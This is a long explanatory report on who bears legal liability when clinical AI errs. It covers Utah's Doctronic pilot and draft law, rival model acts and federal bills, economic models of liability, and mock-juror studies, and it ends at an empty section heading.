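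The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefits after about three months. Doctronic rated its AI's disagreements with physicians as minor-to-moderate risks at worst. An outside team that tried to trick the system found possible vulnerabilities. The absence of incidents is weak evidence that the AI itself is safe, because a physician could catch each mistake before it reached a pharmacy.

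Others object to how Utah judges safety. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes a pattern of companies defining their own benchmarks and promising to study performance later. The Utah office answers that companies may propose benchmarks, but it and the licensing agency must approve them. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law technically does not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but the FDA has signaled it does not plan to intervene.

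### Utah's draft law on clinical AI

The pilots are temporary. On November 24, 2026, the office and state representative Dave Shallenberger published a draft law called "Clinical Artificial Intelligence Governance" for the 2027 legislative session. The draft has no bill number yet, and the office calls it "not set in stone". Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a post on a health AI blog, describes the draft's provisions.

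The draft sorts systems into three classes. An assistive system can draft notes or suggest a diagnosis, but takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides. A directive system follows an approved protocol and acts before any provider reviews the action. An integrated autonomous system diagnoses, makes treatment decisions or prescribes "without meaningful review". Directive and autonomous systems could operate only under an agreement with the office like the one Doctronic has, and no agreement could waive malpractice liability.

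Much depends on what counts as meaningful review. A licensed provider must evaluate "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient, and must be able to change or reject it. The draft excludes five common substitutes:

- spot checks of a sample
- checks made only once the patient has received the output
- confirmation that the software ran or the paperwork is in order
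- a default under which the output takes effect unless a clinician blocks it
- review by someone too overloaded, rushed or poorly informed to judge each output

The later stages of Doctronic's pilot would fail this test because physicians check the renewals afterward or only sample them. The last exclusion is much broader. A lawyer could use it to argue that the overloaded clinic that Giorgetti and colleagues imagined is running an autonomous system without permission, even though a doctor signs every result. The number of scans a hospital assigns per hour could then affect who is liable.

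Hospitals would also have to record each AI tool's current version and class, the patients it is used on, who may act on its output, who is told if it fails and who is legally responsible for it. The state would enforce this through the hospital's license. These records would help injured patients, who today may never find out that software was used in their care. Before using a tool, hospitals would have to get information about how it was built and how it performs. A federal rule that requires certified health record systems to disclose this information ends on December 28.

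### A presumption for clinicians

Under the draft, neither using AI nor declining to use it would by itself breach the standard of care. If a clinician followed a mistaken output, the court would presume that she met the standard of care unless something the system displayed could reasonably have alerted her to the mistake. The patient could rebut this presumption by showing that a reasonable provider would have caught the mistake.

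Suppose the tool had missed the bleed in the woman with the head injury, and the radiologist had accepted its result. He gets the presumption if the screen showed only "no bleed detected", but not if it warned that the scan was too blurred to read reliably. If he gets it, the woman needs an expert to testify that a careful radiologist would have seen the blood on the image, but she needs that expert under existing law too. The presumption may therefore change less for scans than it appears to. It would matter more when the clinician has nothing to check the output against, as with a risk score computed from hundreds of lab values.

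The presumption gives clinicians more protection when a tool displays less about its own uncertainty, so they have less reason to demand one that displays more. It also protects a doctor who follows wrong advice but not one who rejects correct advice, such as the radiologist who dismissed the flag. A doctor thinking about lawsuits would therefore lean toward agreeing with the machine, as Froomkin and colleagues feared.

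The presumption does not protect hospitals or developers, including for how they select, configure, deploy or monitor a system. A patient who loses a case against a doctor can therefore still sue the hospital or developer. A jury would decide what was reasonably detectable, and experiments with mock jurors suggest that its decision may depend on details of how the doctor worked.

### Whoever controls the system

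For systems that act before a clinician reviews the output, the draft would treat whoever controls the system as a health care provider, whom patients could sue for malpractice. This includes the developer and anyone else with the authority or "practical ability" to deploy, configure, steer, limit or switch off the system. Nonalgorithmic notes that the text does not exclude a hospital that only configures the system.

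Under the draft, the patient could recover the full amount from any one controller. This would be a large change in Utah, which in 1986 limited most defendants to paying for their own share of the fault. Suppose an autonomous tool clears the woman's scan, and a jury puts 80 percent of the blame for her $4 million loss on the developer and 20 percent on the hospital, but the developer has only $500,000. Under the ordinary rule, she gets that $500,000 and $800,000 from the hospital. Under the draft, if the hospital is also a controller, it must pay the remaining $3.5 million, before any damages cap.

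That solves her problem with a judgment-proof developer by shifting liability to the hospital. The hospital would then have a strong reason to demand insurance and an indemnity from the developer, or to stay out of the market. The rule also fits poorly with the office's own aim. In *Policy Work*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it wants responsibility to fall "where the real decision was made", but a hospital that could have switched the tool off might pay for a decision that was almost entirely the developer's.

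Developers might benefit from being called providers, because Utah caps damages for pain and suffering at $450,000 in malpractice suits against health care providers, and the cap does not normally protect a product's maker. If it applied, the woman's $4 million would fall to $3.45 million. Legislators could prevent this by adding a sentence to the final text.

### A license for the AI company

The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, would go further than temporary pilots. Its model act for state legislatures would license companies to deliver care through AI, up to "Fully Autonomous AI" that needs no human supervision of individual cases. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes version 2.1, published in September. A company would first get a two-year provisional license, then a full one when its AI performs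 at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". If the state did not decide on an application within 90 days, the company would automatically receive the provisional license based on its own sworn statement.

The act would make it hard to narrow that license later. An earlier version, the Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), requires a supermajority vote for any rule that restricts what AI providers may do. The institute says this would guard against doctors who want to keep out competitors. It also argues that defined liability, billing codes and insurance requirements would give investors certainty.

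In return, the Cicero act would benefit patients by recognizing a provider–patient relationship when an AI service treats a person who relies on it. That relationship is the usual basis for a duty of care, so the company would have trouble arguing that it had only supplied information. Utah's draft reaches a similar result by treating controllers as providers. However, it keeps autonomous systems under agreements that the state can end at any time, whereas delay by the regulator under the Cicero act favors the company.

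Versions of the *Clinical AI Services Act* failed in Idaho and Iowa in 2026. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which circulates model bills among mostly conservative state legislators, has posted the act as a draft for its members to debate, so more states may consider it.

Congress is also looking at payment for the same kind of system. Senator Bill Cassidy, who chairs the Senate's health committee, released a discussion draft of a PATIENT AI Act in October 2026, with comments due on December 1. According to Nonalgorithmic, the draft would have Medicare test payments for AI systems that carry out clinical tasks independently. Payment would not determine liability, but it would put many more patients in the care of autonomous systems, possibly before most states have decided who is responsible for them.

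### What doctors want

The American Medical Association has held for years that developers of autonomous systems should accept liability when those systems fail and carry insurance for it, and that anyone who forces doctors to use a system should bear the resulting liability. It strengthened this position in October 2026 with a framework that objects to developers' indemnity clauses, and in November with a call for laws protecting doctors who use an AI product as intended.

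Utah's draft gives doctors much of this. Its presumption protects many doctors who rely on a faulty output, and it bars hospitals from requiring anyone to use a tool as a condition of employment or payment. The Association would instead let hospitals require the tool but make them liable for the consequences. That rule may be more practical, since a hospital would struggle to run its radiology department both with and without the tool.

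If a statute took the meaning of "as intended" from the developer's terms, a developer could remove a doctor's legal protection by describing its product narrowly enough. Doximity and OpenAI already disclaim diagnosis and treatment in their terms. A carefully written law would define intended use by how the developer markets the product and how it knows doctors use it.

### Shielding developers or exposing them

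Proposals in Congress would change AI liability in opposite ways. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. It would give developers immunity from civil suits over errors their AI makes when a doctor or other licensed professional uses it to serve a client. To qualify, developers would have to publish how the model was trained, tested and instructed to behave, and tell professionals about its known failures. The immunity would not cover recklessness or deliberate misconduct.

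The RISE Act would go further than the learned intermediary rule, which is a defense only against claims about warnings, because it would also block claims that the tool was badly designed. If a scan-reading tool missed the woman's bleed, she could sue only the radiologist and the hospital, and she would get nothing if both had acted reasonably. Combined with a presumption like Utah's, the act could fairly often leave patients with no one to hold liable.

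The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people sue AI developers in federal court for defective design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about the product. It would classify AI systems as products, settling a long argument over whether software is a product, as the European Union has done by directive. Hospitals and other deployers would be liable in the developer's place mainly if they substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. The bill would also void contract terms that unreasonably limit liability, so a developer could not rely on a contract that caps its liability at $100. A House draft from October 2026 would also make it easier to sue developers.

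The table sets out who would gain and who would pay under each approach.

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Who gains most | Who bears more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah's draft | Open for comment, for the 2027 session | Clinicians, and patients of autonomous systems | Developers, and hospitals that control a system |
| Cicero Institute's model act | Failed in Idaho and Iowa | AI companies and their investors | Regulators, who must act within 90 days |
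| American Medical Association's policy | A position, not a bill | Doctors | Developers, and those who require a tool |
| PATIENT AI Act | Discussion draft | Developers of autonomous systems | Medicare, if the test goes ahead |
| RISE Act | Introduced in 2025, not passed | Developers that disclose | Doctors, hospitals and uncompensated patients |
| AI LEAD Act | Introduced in 2025, not passed | Patients | Developers |
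| House draft | Draft | Patients | Developers |

The two Senate bills from 2025 will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless it passes them first. Their sponsors can reintroduce them, but it is not yet clear that either approach can win a majority.

### California's bar on blaming the AI

A narrower California law, AB 316, has been in force since January 1, 2026. It bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If a hospital's AI agent cancels a patient's follow-up scan and her cancer spreads, neither the hospital nor the developer can argue in its defense that the agent acted on its own.

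Under AB 316, the patient still has to prove negligence or a defect to hold the hospital or the developer liable. The defendants can still argue that the cancellation did not cause her injury, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault. The hospital can blame the developer for the agent's behavior, and the developer can blame the hospital for letting the agent cancel scans. The law removes a defense that courts might well have rejected anyway, since software is not a legal person and cannot share the blame. Its main use may be to stop defendants from making that argument to a jury.

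## Economic models of liability, care and customer trust

The bills in Congress and state legislatures would change how much a developer or hospital pays when a patient is hurt. Economists have long modeled how firms respond to such changes, usually by assuming that a firm takes a precaution only if doing so saves the firm more than it costs. In these models, a firm that pays for less than the full harm it causes takes too little care, unless customers or regulators push it to take more.

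### The Hand test when a firm pays a tenth of the loss

Learned Hand's formula requires a precaution if its cost (B) is less than the reduction in the probability of harm (P) times the loss (L).

Suppose a second reading of a scan costs $40 and prevents one $1 million injury in every 5,000 scans. The expected loss it prevents, P × L, is $1 million ÷ 5,000, or $200 per scan. This is more than the $40 cost, so the hospital should pay for the reading. A hospital that bears the whole loss will pay for it even if it cares only about money.

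If damages caps, contract terms and patients who never sue left the hospital paying only 10 percent of the losses, the second reading would save it $20 per scan but still cost $40, so the hospital would skip it.

The risk of losing business could restore the hospital's incentive to pay for second readings. Over 5,000 scans, second readings cost $200,000 and save the hospital $100,000 in liability, so they are worth paying for only if an injury also costs it an average of at least $100,000 in lost profit. If patients trace only one injury in ten to the hospital, each traced injury must cost it at least $1 million in lost profit, because the other nine don't drive customers away. In general, the lost profit per traced injury must be at least (B ÷ P − s × L) ÷ t, where s is the share of losses the firm bears and t is the share of injuries that patients trace to it.

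| Share of losses the hospital bears | What a second reading saves it per scan | Lost profit needed per injury if patients trace all of them | Lost profit needed per traced injury if they trace one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $200 | None | None |
| 20% | $40 | None | None |
| 10% | $20 | $100,000 | $1 million |
| 0% | $0 | $200,000 | $2 million |

If each patient who leaves would have brought the hospital $2,000 in future profit, a loss of $100,000 means that 50 patients leave over one injury, which could happen after a story in the local paper. A loss of $1 million means that 500 leave, which would take a scandal.

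### When customers can discipline a firm

Lost business can discipline a firm only if patients see the harm, know its cause and can go elsewhere. In medicine, patients often can't do any of these things.

A missed tumor can look like the ordinary course of the disease, so the patient may never suspect a mistake. If she does, she may not know whether the radiologist, the hospital or the software made it, especially if her chart doesn't mention the software. Her departure alone costs the hospital very little unless other patients hear about the mistake, and a confidential settlement may keep them from hearing. A patient who arrives at an emergency department with a head injury cannot go elsewhere, and leaving is hard in a town with one hospital or for a worker whose employer chose the health insurer.

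The lost business also has to hurt the firm that made the mistake. A patient can leave a hospital but not the developer of its scan-reading tool, because the developer's customer is the hospital. The hospital can judge the tool much better than a patient can, since it sees thousands of results, and it can buy from someone else next year. But it has to measure the tool's errors first, and it has less reason to do so if it doesn't pay for them.

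Measuring how often patients leave requires surveys and historical evidence from hospitals and drug makers that patients could not fully sue.

*AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (Luan, Singh and Dai, 2026) cites a 2018 model by Fong and Liu in which liability disciplines short-lived providers but can weaken the reputational incentives of long-lived ones. If that holds for AI companies, liability matters most for young firms that have no reputation to protect, though these firms are also the least able to pay damages.

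### Firms with too little to lose

An injurer with $30,000 treats a $100,000 judgment the same as a $30,000 one, because it cannot lose more than it has. Shavell (1986) built a formal model on this observation in *The Judgment Proof Problem*.

In the model, an injurer spends x on care. More care lowers the probability of an accident, p(x), and an accident causes a loss of ℓ. The efficient level of care minimizes x + p(x)ℓ. This applies the Hand test one dollar at a time, adding care as long as another dollar prevents more than a dollar of expected harm. Under strict liability, an injurer that is indifferent to risk and has assets y smaller than ℓ minimizes x + p(x)y instead, so it takes too little care. If its assets are low enough, it takes none.

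The problem is smaller under negligence, because a firm that takes proper care owes nothing. Imagine a small AI developer that has $400,000 and a 20 percent chance of causing a $1 million injury this year. Extra testing would cost $60,000 and cut the chance to 10 percent, which would reduce the expected harm by $100,000.

- Under strict liability, testing cuts its expected payment from $80,000 to $40,000. It saves $40,000 and skips the testing.
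- Under negligence, testing cuts its expected payment from $80,000 to nothing. It saves $80,000 and does the testing.

A developer with less than $300,000 skips the testing under either rule. The advantage of negligence also depends on courts being able to tell whether a developer tested enough, and patients have found it hard to prove how software went wrong.

One flaw in a medical AI system can injure many patients, a risk that worries insurers and makes this problem worse. If a faulty update causes 20 injuries of $1 million each, a developer with $5 million is bankrupt after the fifth, and the other 15 cost it nothing. A start-up with $5 million in cash has more to lose if investors value it at $500 million, which gives it good reason to fear a scandal. A company that will run out of money in three months lacks that reason and may be tempted to release the update early.

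A firm with few assets has little reason to buy liability insurance. If Shavell's injurer with $30,000 bought $100,000 of coverage, seven-tenths of the premium would cover losses it would never have borne. A state can make insurance compulsory, and Utah comes close by requiring companies in its pilots to insure or self-insure. Compulsory insurance works well if the insurer can observe the firm's precautions and charge more when they are missing. If it can't, a fully insured firm gains nothing from being careful, and in the model it takes no care. An insurer can easily check whether a developer ran a validation study but would struggle to check how hard the engineers looked for rare failures.

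A state could also require firms to hold minimum assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, notes that this may keep some firms with low assets out of an activity. A developer that can afford expected losses of $100,000 a year may not have the $2 million that a rare disaster would cost.

Another remedy is to make a richer party pay. Utah's draft law would do this by letting a patient collect full damages from a hospital that controls an autonomous system. Shavell expected such rules to reduce risk to the extent that the richer party can control what the injurer does. A hospital can refuse to buy a tool or switch it off, but it can't retrain it. A standard result in economics is that it doesn't matter how a regulator divides penalties among the parties to an accident. Pommey (2026) shows that this result fails when some parties can't pay, so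 it matters which parties lawmakers make liable.

### Can markets and regulators replace lawsuits?

Shavell and the Stanford economist Mitchell Polinsky later argued in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010) that many firms that can afford to pay for injuries perhaps should not have to. They compared the benefits of product liability with its costs and found the case for it weak for widely sold products such as drugs and cars.

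They count only the safety that liability adds to what firms would provide anyway. Sales can collapse when a product hurts people. Tylenol's market share fell from 35 percent to 5 percent in 1982 after seven people died from contaminated capsules. Odwalla, a juice company, lost 90 percent of its sales in 1996 after bacteria in its products killed one person and made 60 ill. Regulators also set safety standards, and they and journalists pay most attention to widely used products. If these pressures have already led a carmaker to fit a safety feature, the threat of a lawsuit does not make the car any safer.

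Makers of small aircraft spent about nine times as much on liability in the 1980s as in the 1970s, but researchers found no fall in fatal accidents that they could link to the increase. Studies of cars and of a childhood vaccine also found no measurable safety benefit from liability.

Polinsky and Shavell make similar arguments about compensation. Many injured people already have health or disability insurance, so liability provides only part of their compensation. It is also an expensive way to compensate them, because the two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal costs for every dollar that reaches a victim. Liability can help consumers by raising the price of a dangerous product, which signals its risk, but the signal is useful only if they would otherwise misjudge that risk.

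They admit several exceptions. Customers react weakly to harm that is small, rare, delayed, concealed or hard to trace to a product. Lawsuits can reveal dangers and so strengthen the market and the regulators. The argument also does not cover people who are not a firm's customers, such as fishermen harmed by an oil spill, because they cannot respond by taking their business elsewhere.

In *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, the law professors Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) replied that this was far too little evidence for abolishing a whole body of law. Under Polinsky and Shavell's argument, someone burned by a toaster could recover nothing from its manufacturer, even if she could prove that the company had carelessly ignored the risk of fire. Goldberg and Zipursky also thought the two had applied the burden of proof unfairly. Few studies of liability's effect on safety existed, and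 most had weak data, yet Polinsky and Shavell counted the lack of clear proof against liability while accepting a handful of anecdotes as proof that markets work.

Some evidence pointed the other way. A 1991 study of car safety found that liability had contributed to most of the improvements it examined and had sped up some of them. In interviews from 1983, executives of large firms indicated that liability influenced product design more than regulation or reputation did, though its signals were often vague. Goldberg and Zipursky considered aircraft and vaccines poor tests because these products are so unlike ordinary ones. A plane maker, for example, has to prevent crashes to have a working product.

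They also pointed out that markets react late. Defective Firestone tires, for example, probably caused several hundred deaths over several years before the recall. Lawsuits often uncover facts that journalists and regulators then use, so removing lawsuits could weaken the pressures that are supposed to replace them.

Their last objection is that, as a matter of principle, a person wrongfully injured by a product should be able to hold its maker accountable, whatever the effect on safety. Polinsky and Shavell expressly left fairness out of their calculation, so better accident statistics would not settle this part of the dispute. Sie (2025), in *Medical AI, Civil Recourse Theory, and No-Fault Compensation*, tries to defend the traditional basis of tort law while proposing no-fault payments to patients harmed by medical AI, so that they would not have to prove what went wrong.

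Among medical AI products, the case against liability is strongest for a popular chatbot. Its users are its customers, they can switch in seconds, and reporters are eager to write about its mistakes. But regulation of chatbots is weak, since the FDA has not reviewed them as medical devices, and users may not realize that bad advice made them worse. The case is much weaker for a scan-reading tool. The patient is more like the fisherman than the Tylenol buyer, because she neither chose the tool nor paid its developer. Only the hospital can punish the developer by dropping the tool, and it has less reason to do so if it isn't liable for the tool's mistakes.

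Customers can also punish a firm that doesn't deserve it. Audi's American sales fell 69 percent in the 1980s after reports that its cars accelerated suddenly, and a government study later attributed the acceleration to driver error. One well-publicized error could similarly lead hospitals to drop a tool that prevents more injuries than it causes.

### A model of doctors and explainable AI

*Explainability matters* (Wei, Verona and colleagues, 2025) models how liability rules affect a doctor who receives a diagnosis from an AI system. It compares an "Oracle", which gives no reasons, with an "AI Colleague", which explains its conclusion as well as another doctor would. In the model, only the doctor makes a choice, and she wants only to minimize her own liability.

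With the Oracle, she either agrees or disagrees. L is the full cost of liability.

| | AI is right | AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor agrees | She pays nothing | She pays part of L, because the manufacturer may share the blame |
| Doctor disagrees | She pays L | She pays nothing |

If L is $1 million, her share when both are wrong is $200,000, and the system is right 80 percent of the time, then agreeing costs her an average of $40,000 (20 percent of $200,000) and disagreeing costs her an average of $800,000 (80 percent of $1 million). At these amounts, she pays less on average by agreeing with any system that is right more than one time in six. Even if she had to pay the full $1 million for a shared mistake, she would agree with any system that is right more than half the time. Wei and colleagues call this a new form of defensive medicine, meaning care that protects the doctor from lawsuits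 rather than helping the patient.

With the AI Colleague, the doctor pays the full L for any wrong decision, because the explanation gave her a fair chance to spot the problem. She can agree every time or assess each output herself. How well she assesses them depends on the system's accuracy p, its explainability E and her own diligence k, each from 0 to 1. By assumption, she catches a share k × p × E of the system's errors and wrongly rejects a share (1 − k) × (1 − p × E) of its correct outputs.

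A doctor with diligence of 0.8 who always agreed with a 70 percent accurate system would pay $300,000 on average. If the system's explanations were perfect, using her own judgment would lower that to $174,000, because she would catch 56 percent of the errors and wrongly reject 6 percent of the correct outputs. If explainability were only 0.5, she would catch 28 percent, wrongly reject 13 percent and expect to pay $307,000, so she would be slightly better off always agreeing.

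The diligence at which the two strategies cost the same is

k = (1 − pE) ÷ [(1 − p)E + 1 − pE].

With perfect explanations, this is 0.5 at any accuracy below 100 percent. With explainability of 0.5, it rises from 0.81 for a system that is right 70 percent of the time to 0.95 for one that is right 95 percent of the time. So unless the explanations are perfect, a more accurate system gives fewer doctors a legal reason to check it. Froomkin and colleagues had a similar fear.

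Explanations also shift liability from the manufacturer to the doctor, which gives manufacturers a reason to supply them. But if an explanation misrepresents how the system reached its answer and misleads a diligent doctor, Wei and colleagues would hold the manufacturer responsible. They want regulators to consider explainability as well as accuracy when certifying diagnostic systems.

The results follow from invented payoffs and formulas, with no data on real doctors or lawsuits. In the Oracle case, the doctor decides without using what she knows about the patient, which exaggerates her incentive to agree with the AI. The assumption that she pays L for rejecting correct advice suits diagnosis better than treatment, where a doctor who gives standard care is fairly safe from liability. The model also assumes that checking takes no time. It leaves out the developer's choice of how much to spend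 on accuracy and patients' choice of whether to come back, so it cannot show whether the need to keep patients' trust would make the doctor or the developer more careful.

### Models with more than one decision-maker

In other recent models, a firm responds as well. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (Xiao, 2026) models an online platform that chooses how many doctors to employ and what share of each loss they bear. The doctors then choose between confirming the AI's diagnosis, which is right 90 percent of the time, and making their own, which is right 95 percent of the time but takes twice as long. An error costs 2,000 (the currency is unspecified), so an independent diagnosis prevents an average loss of 100, but it costs the doctor 60 in extra effort. Doctors therefore work independently only if they bear more than 60 percent of the loss.

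In Xiao's model, the platform does best by setting doctors' share of liability at 40 percent, so they keep confirming the AI's answers. Five doctors can then handle the 50 patients who arrive each hour, whereas independent diagnosis would need at least nine. Xiao picked the numbers to illustrate the model, and the result depends heavily on an assumed cost of shifting liability onto doctors. The model also assumes that doctors do worse with AI than without it, which is open to question. Patients arrive at the same rate however many errors the platform makes, so the model can include lost trust only as part of the fixed cost of an error.

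In a model by Luan and colleagues, a developer chooses how accurate its AI system is for two groups of patients, one of which is more expensive to serve well. The doctor is liable if she follows a wrong recommendation for a patient in the group with less accurate recommendations. When liability is low, she uses the AI less for those patients. When it is higher, the developer invests in accuracy for them or makes the system equally accurate for both groups, and she uses the AI more again. Liability for doctors can therefore change what developers build, but only if it is large enough. The model covers discrimination claims but not malpractice.

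Malpractice liability can also affect when doctors use AI. Dai and Singh (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence on Call*, model that choice under two liability schemes, including one in which courts use the AI's output to enforce the current standard of care. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Liability Concerns* (2023) reports that, in modeling by Dai and his colleagues, doctors consulted AI less when they were less sure what to do.

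Chopard and Musy (2025), in *Optimal Liability Rules for Combined Human-AI Health Care Decisions*, find that strict liability for AI producers combined with fault-based liability for users leads both to take efficient care. Europe will have roughly this combination under its revised product liability directive and national negligence law. They also find that putting all the liability on the physician can be efficient. In practice, that would probably require doctors to pass the cost back to developers through prices or contracts, and few doctors have the bargaining power to do so.

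Mao, Huang and Shen (2026), in *Optimal Liability Design for Medical AI*, model doctors who can give the standard treatment, use their own judgment or follow the AI. When the outcome of the standard treatment is uncertain enough, the optimal liability in their model can become stricter at first as the AI improves, and looser only later.

*Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (Chan, 2026) studies AI that acts as the doctor and finds that the best liability rule depends on what the medical record can prove. In the earlier example, a man on lisinopril told Doctronic's AI that his last blood test was fine. If the record shows what the AI asked, what he answered and what the test found, a court can make the company pay for the AI's mistakes and not for his. If the record is too sparse to separate the AI's mistakes from his, a payment large enough to keep the company careful also insures him against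 his own carelessness. In some conditions, the best available rule is no liability. The developer also designs much of the record, so it can limit its future liability by choosing what the system asks, warns about and stores.

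## How mock jurors assign blame when AI is involved

The economic models take a doctor's liability as given, but in an American malpractice trial a jury decides it. Since hardly any such trials have centered on AI, researchers have studied mock jurors, participants who read an invented case and judge it as a juror would. In most of these experiments, people judged doctors who rejected correct AI advice more harshly than doctors who followed incorrect AI advice, though the size of the difference varied considerably.

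### An unusual dose of chemotherapy

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) surveyed about 2,000 American adults in March 2020, matched to the population by age, race and sex. Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an approved AI system to recommend chemotherapy doses. The system recommended either the standard dose, 900 milligrams every three weeks, or a dose five times as large. The doctor either accepted the recommendation or rejected it and gave the other dose. The treatment harmed the woman in all four versions. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, so a higher rating means a lower risk of liability.

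Tobia and colleagues compared four models of how jurors might think:

- **Follow the AI.** Jurors blame a doctor who rejects the AI's advice, whatever the dose.
- **Follow standard care.** Jurors blame a doctor who gives the unusual dose, whatever the AI recommended. This is how Price, Gerke and Cohen's scheme describes existing law.
- **Follow both.** Jurors give the doctor credit for the standard dose and for the AI's support.
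- **Discretion.** Jurors leave the choice to the doctor, and neither factor matters much.

The average ratings fit "follow both" best.

| Dose the doctor gave | The AI had recommended it | The AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (900 mg) | 5.77 | 4.55 |
| Nonstandard (4,500 mg) | 5.09 | 3.87 |

Jurors' ratings improved by 1.22 points when the AI had recommended the dose given, whether or not that dose was standard. Giving the standard dose improved ratings by 0.68 points, regardless of what the AI had recommended. Jurors therefore considered both the AI's recommendation and standard care.

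Most participants in Tobia and colleagues' study seem to have considered both the AI and standard care, since 77 percent rated the importance of both factors at or above the midpoint of the scale. Ratings also formed a single cluster when the two factors conflicted. If the averages had come from two groups, one that cared only about the AI and another that cared only about standard care, those ratings should have split into a high and a low cluster.

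Under Price and colleagues' scheme, a doctor who gives the large dose on the AI's advice faces more legal risk than one who refuses, but participants leaned slightly the other way, rating the first doctor 5.09 and the second 4.55. In their response, *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability* (2021), Price and colleagues noted that liability is likely to influence whether doctors follow AI advice. If doctors expect juries to think as these participants did, they have less reason to use AI only to confirm what they already planned to do.

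One weakness is that Tobia and colleagues excluded 704 of the 2,060 people who finished the study, nearly all for failing comprehension checks. That left 401 people who had read about a doctor accepting standard advice but only 284 who had read about one rejecting nonstandard advice. If the two groups started out equal in size, the first lost about 22 percent of its members and the second about 45 percent, so the people who remained may not be comparable. This is less worrying because Tobia and colleagues got the same results when they included everyone.

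### The same case in 2023, and in Germany

For *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 American and 1,358 German adults, who imagined being jurors. In 2023 and 2024 they also questioned 248 German physicians, who imagined being the court's medical expert.

| What the doctor did | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
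|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Gave the nonstandard dose, as the AI advised | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Gave the standard dose against the AI's advice | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Gave the nonstandard dose against the AI's advice | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints the physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, evidently a misprint on a scale that ends at 7.)

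The American ratings were in the same order as in 2020 but much closer together. The gap between accepting and rejecting standard advice fell from 1.90 points to 0.71, mostly because the rating of the doctor who gave the large dose against the AI's advice rose from 3.87 to 4.74.

Tacconelli and colleagues call their result a replication, but it replicated the order of the ratings, not their size. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys, and many more people had used AI by 2023. The participants came from different commercial panels. The first survey asked about "a reasonable physician", while the second asked about "other reasonably careful medical practitioners" and mentioned the AI's advice in the statement that participants rated. The second also excluded a larger share of its American participants, 48 percent compared with 34 percent. Any of these differences could have affected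 the ratings, and comparing the two surveys cannot separate their effects. Testing both wordings on the same panel at the same time would at least show how much the wording matters.

The German physicians were more lenient than either group of laypeople, and they rated the doctor who followed the AI equally well whichever dose it had recommended. Tacconelli and colleagues still classify the physicians as favoring both following the AI and providing standard care. But the effect of standard care was not statistically significant in this group, so "follow the AI" describes their ratings about as well. All of the physicians worked at academic hospitals, and they may have less courtroom experience than the experts German judges usually appoint.

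When the AI recommended the unusual dose, all three groups rated accepting and rejecting it about equally. Tacconelli and colleagues call these ratings statistically equivalent, but their test was loose. For American adults, it could rule out only a gap larger than about 0.8 points, more than the 0.71 they treat as meaningful elsewhere. The confidence intervals are more informative. For the Americans, the interval runs from 0.10 points in favor of rejecting the advice to 0.36 in favor of accepting it, so any real difference is small. Among the German physicians, the gap could be as large as 0.67 in favor of accepting.

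All the averages in this second survey are above the midpoint of 4, so the typical participant thought even the lowest-rated decision could have been reasonable. A drop from 5.5 to 4.7 might therefore change fewer verdicts than it seems to.

### A missed brain bleed and a missed cancer

In a 2025 *NEJM AI* study by Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues, participants read about a radiologist who had missed an abnormality and was being sued, then answered yes or no to whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that 652 people judged a case involving a missed brain bleed and 682 judged one involving a missed cancer. Each person read one of five versions, which differed only in the information they included about the AI.

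| What participants learned | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and is wrong about 1% of the scans it clears | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI caught it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI caught it, but half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version of the case. When the AI had caught the bleed, the share of mock jurors who sided with the patient was almost 17 percentage points higher than when no AI was used. For the cancer, it was more than 13 points higher. When the AI had made the same mistake as the radiologist, jurors were not clearly less likely to side with the patient. The drop from 56 to 50 percent could easily be chance, because each version had only roughly 130 people and each percentage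 is uncertain by eight or nine points in either direction.

These results help explain the chemotherapy experiments. Because those experiments had no version without AI, they could not show whether agreeing with the AI protects a doctor or disagreeing with it hurts her. For missed scans, at least, the effect seems to come mostly from disagreeing. That counts against the radiologist who dismissed a correct flag in the head injury case.

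Telling participants about the AI's error rates greatly helped the radiologist in the brain bleed case. When the AI had caught the bleed, the disclosure cut support for the patient by 24 points, to slightly below the level with no AI. In the cancer case, the two disclosures moved opinion by only six or seven points, which may be due to chance. Bernstein and colleagues suggested that participants saw the two illnesses and their outcomes differently.

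### What the two error rates measure

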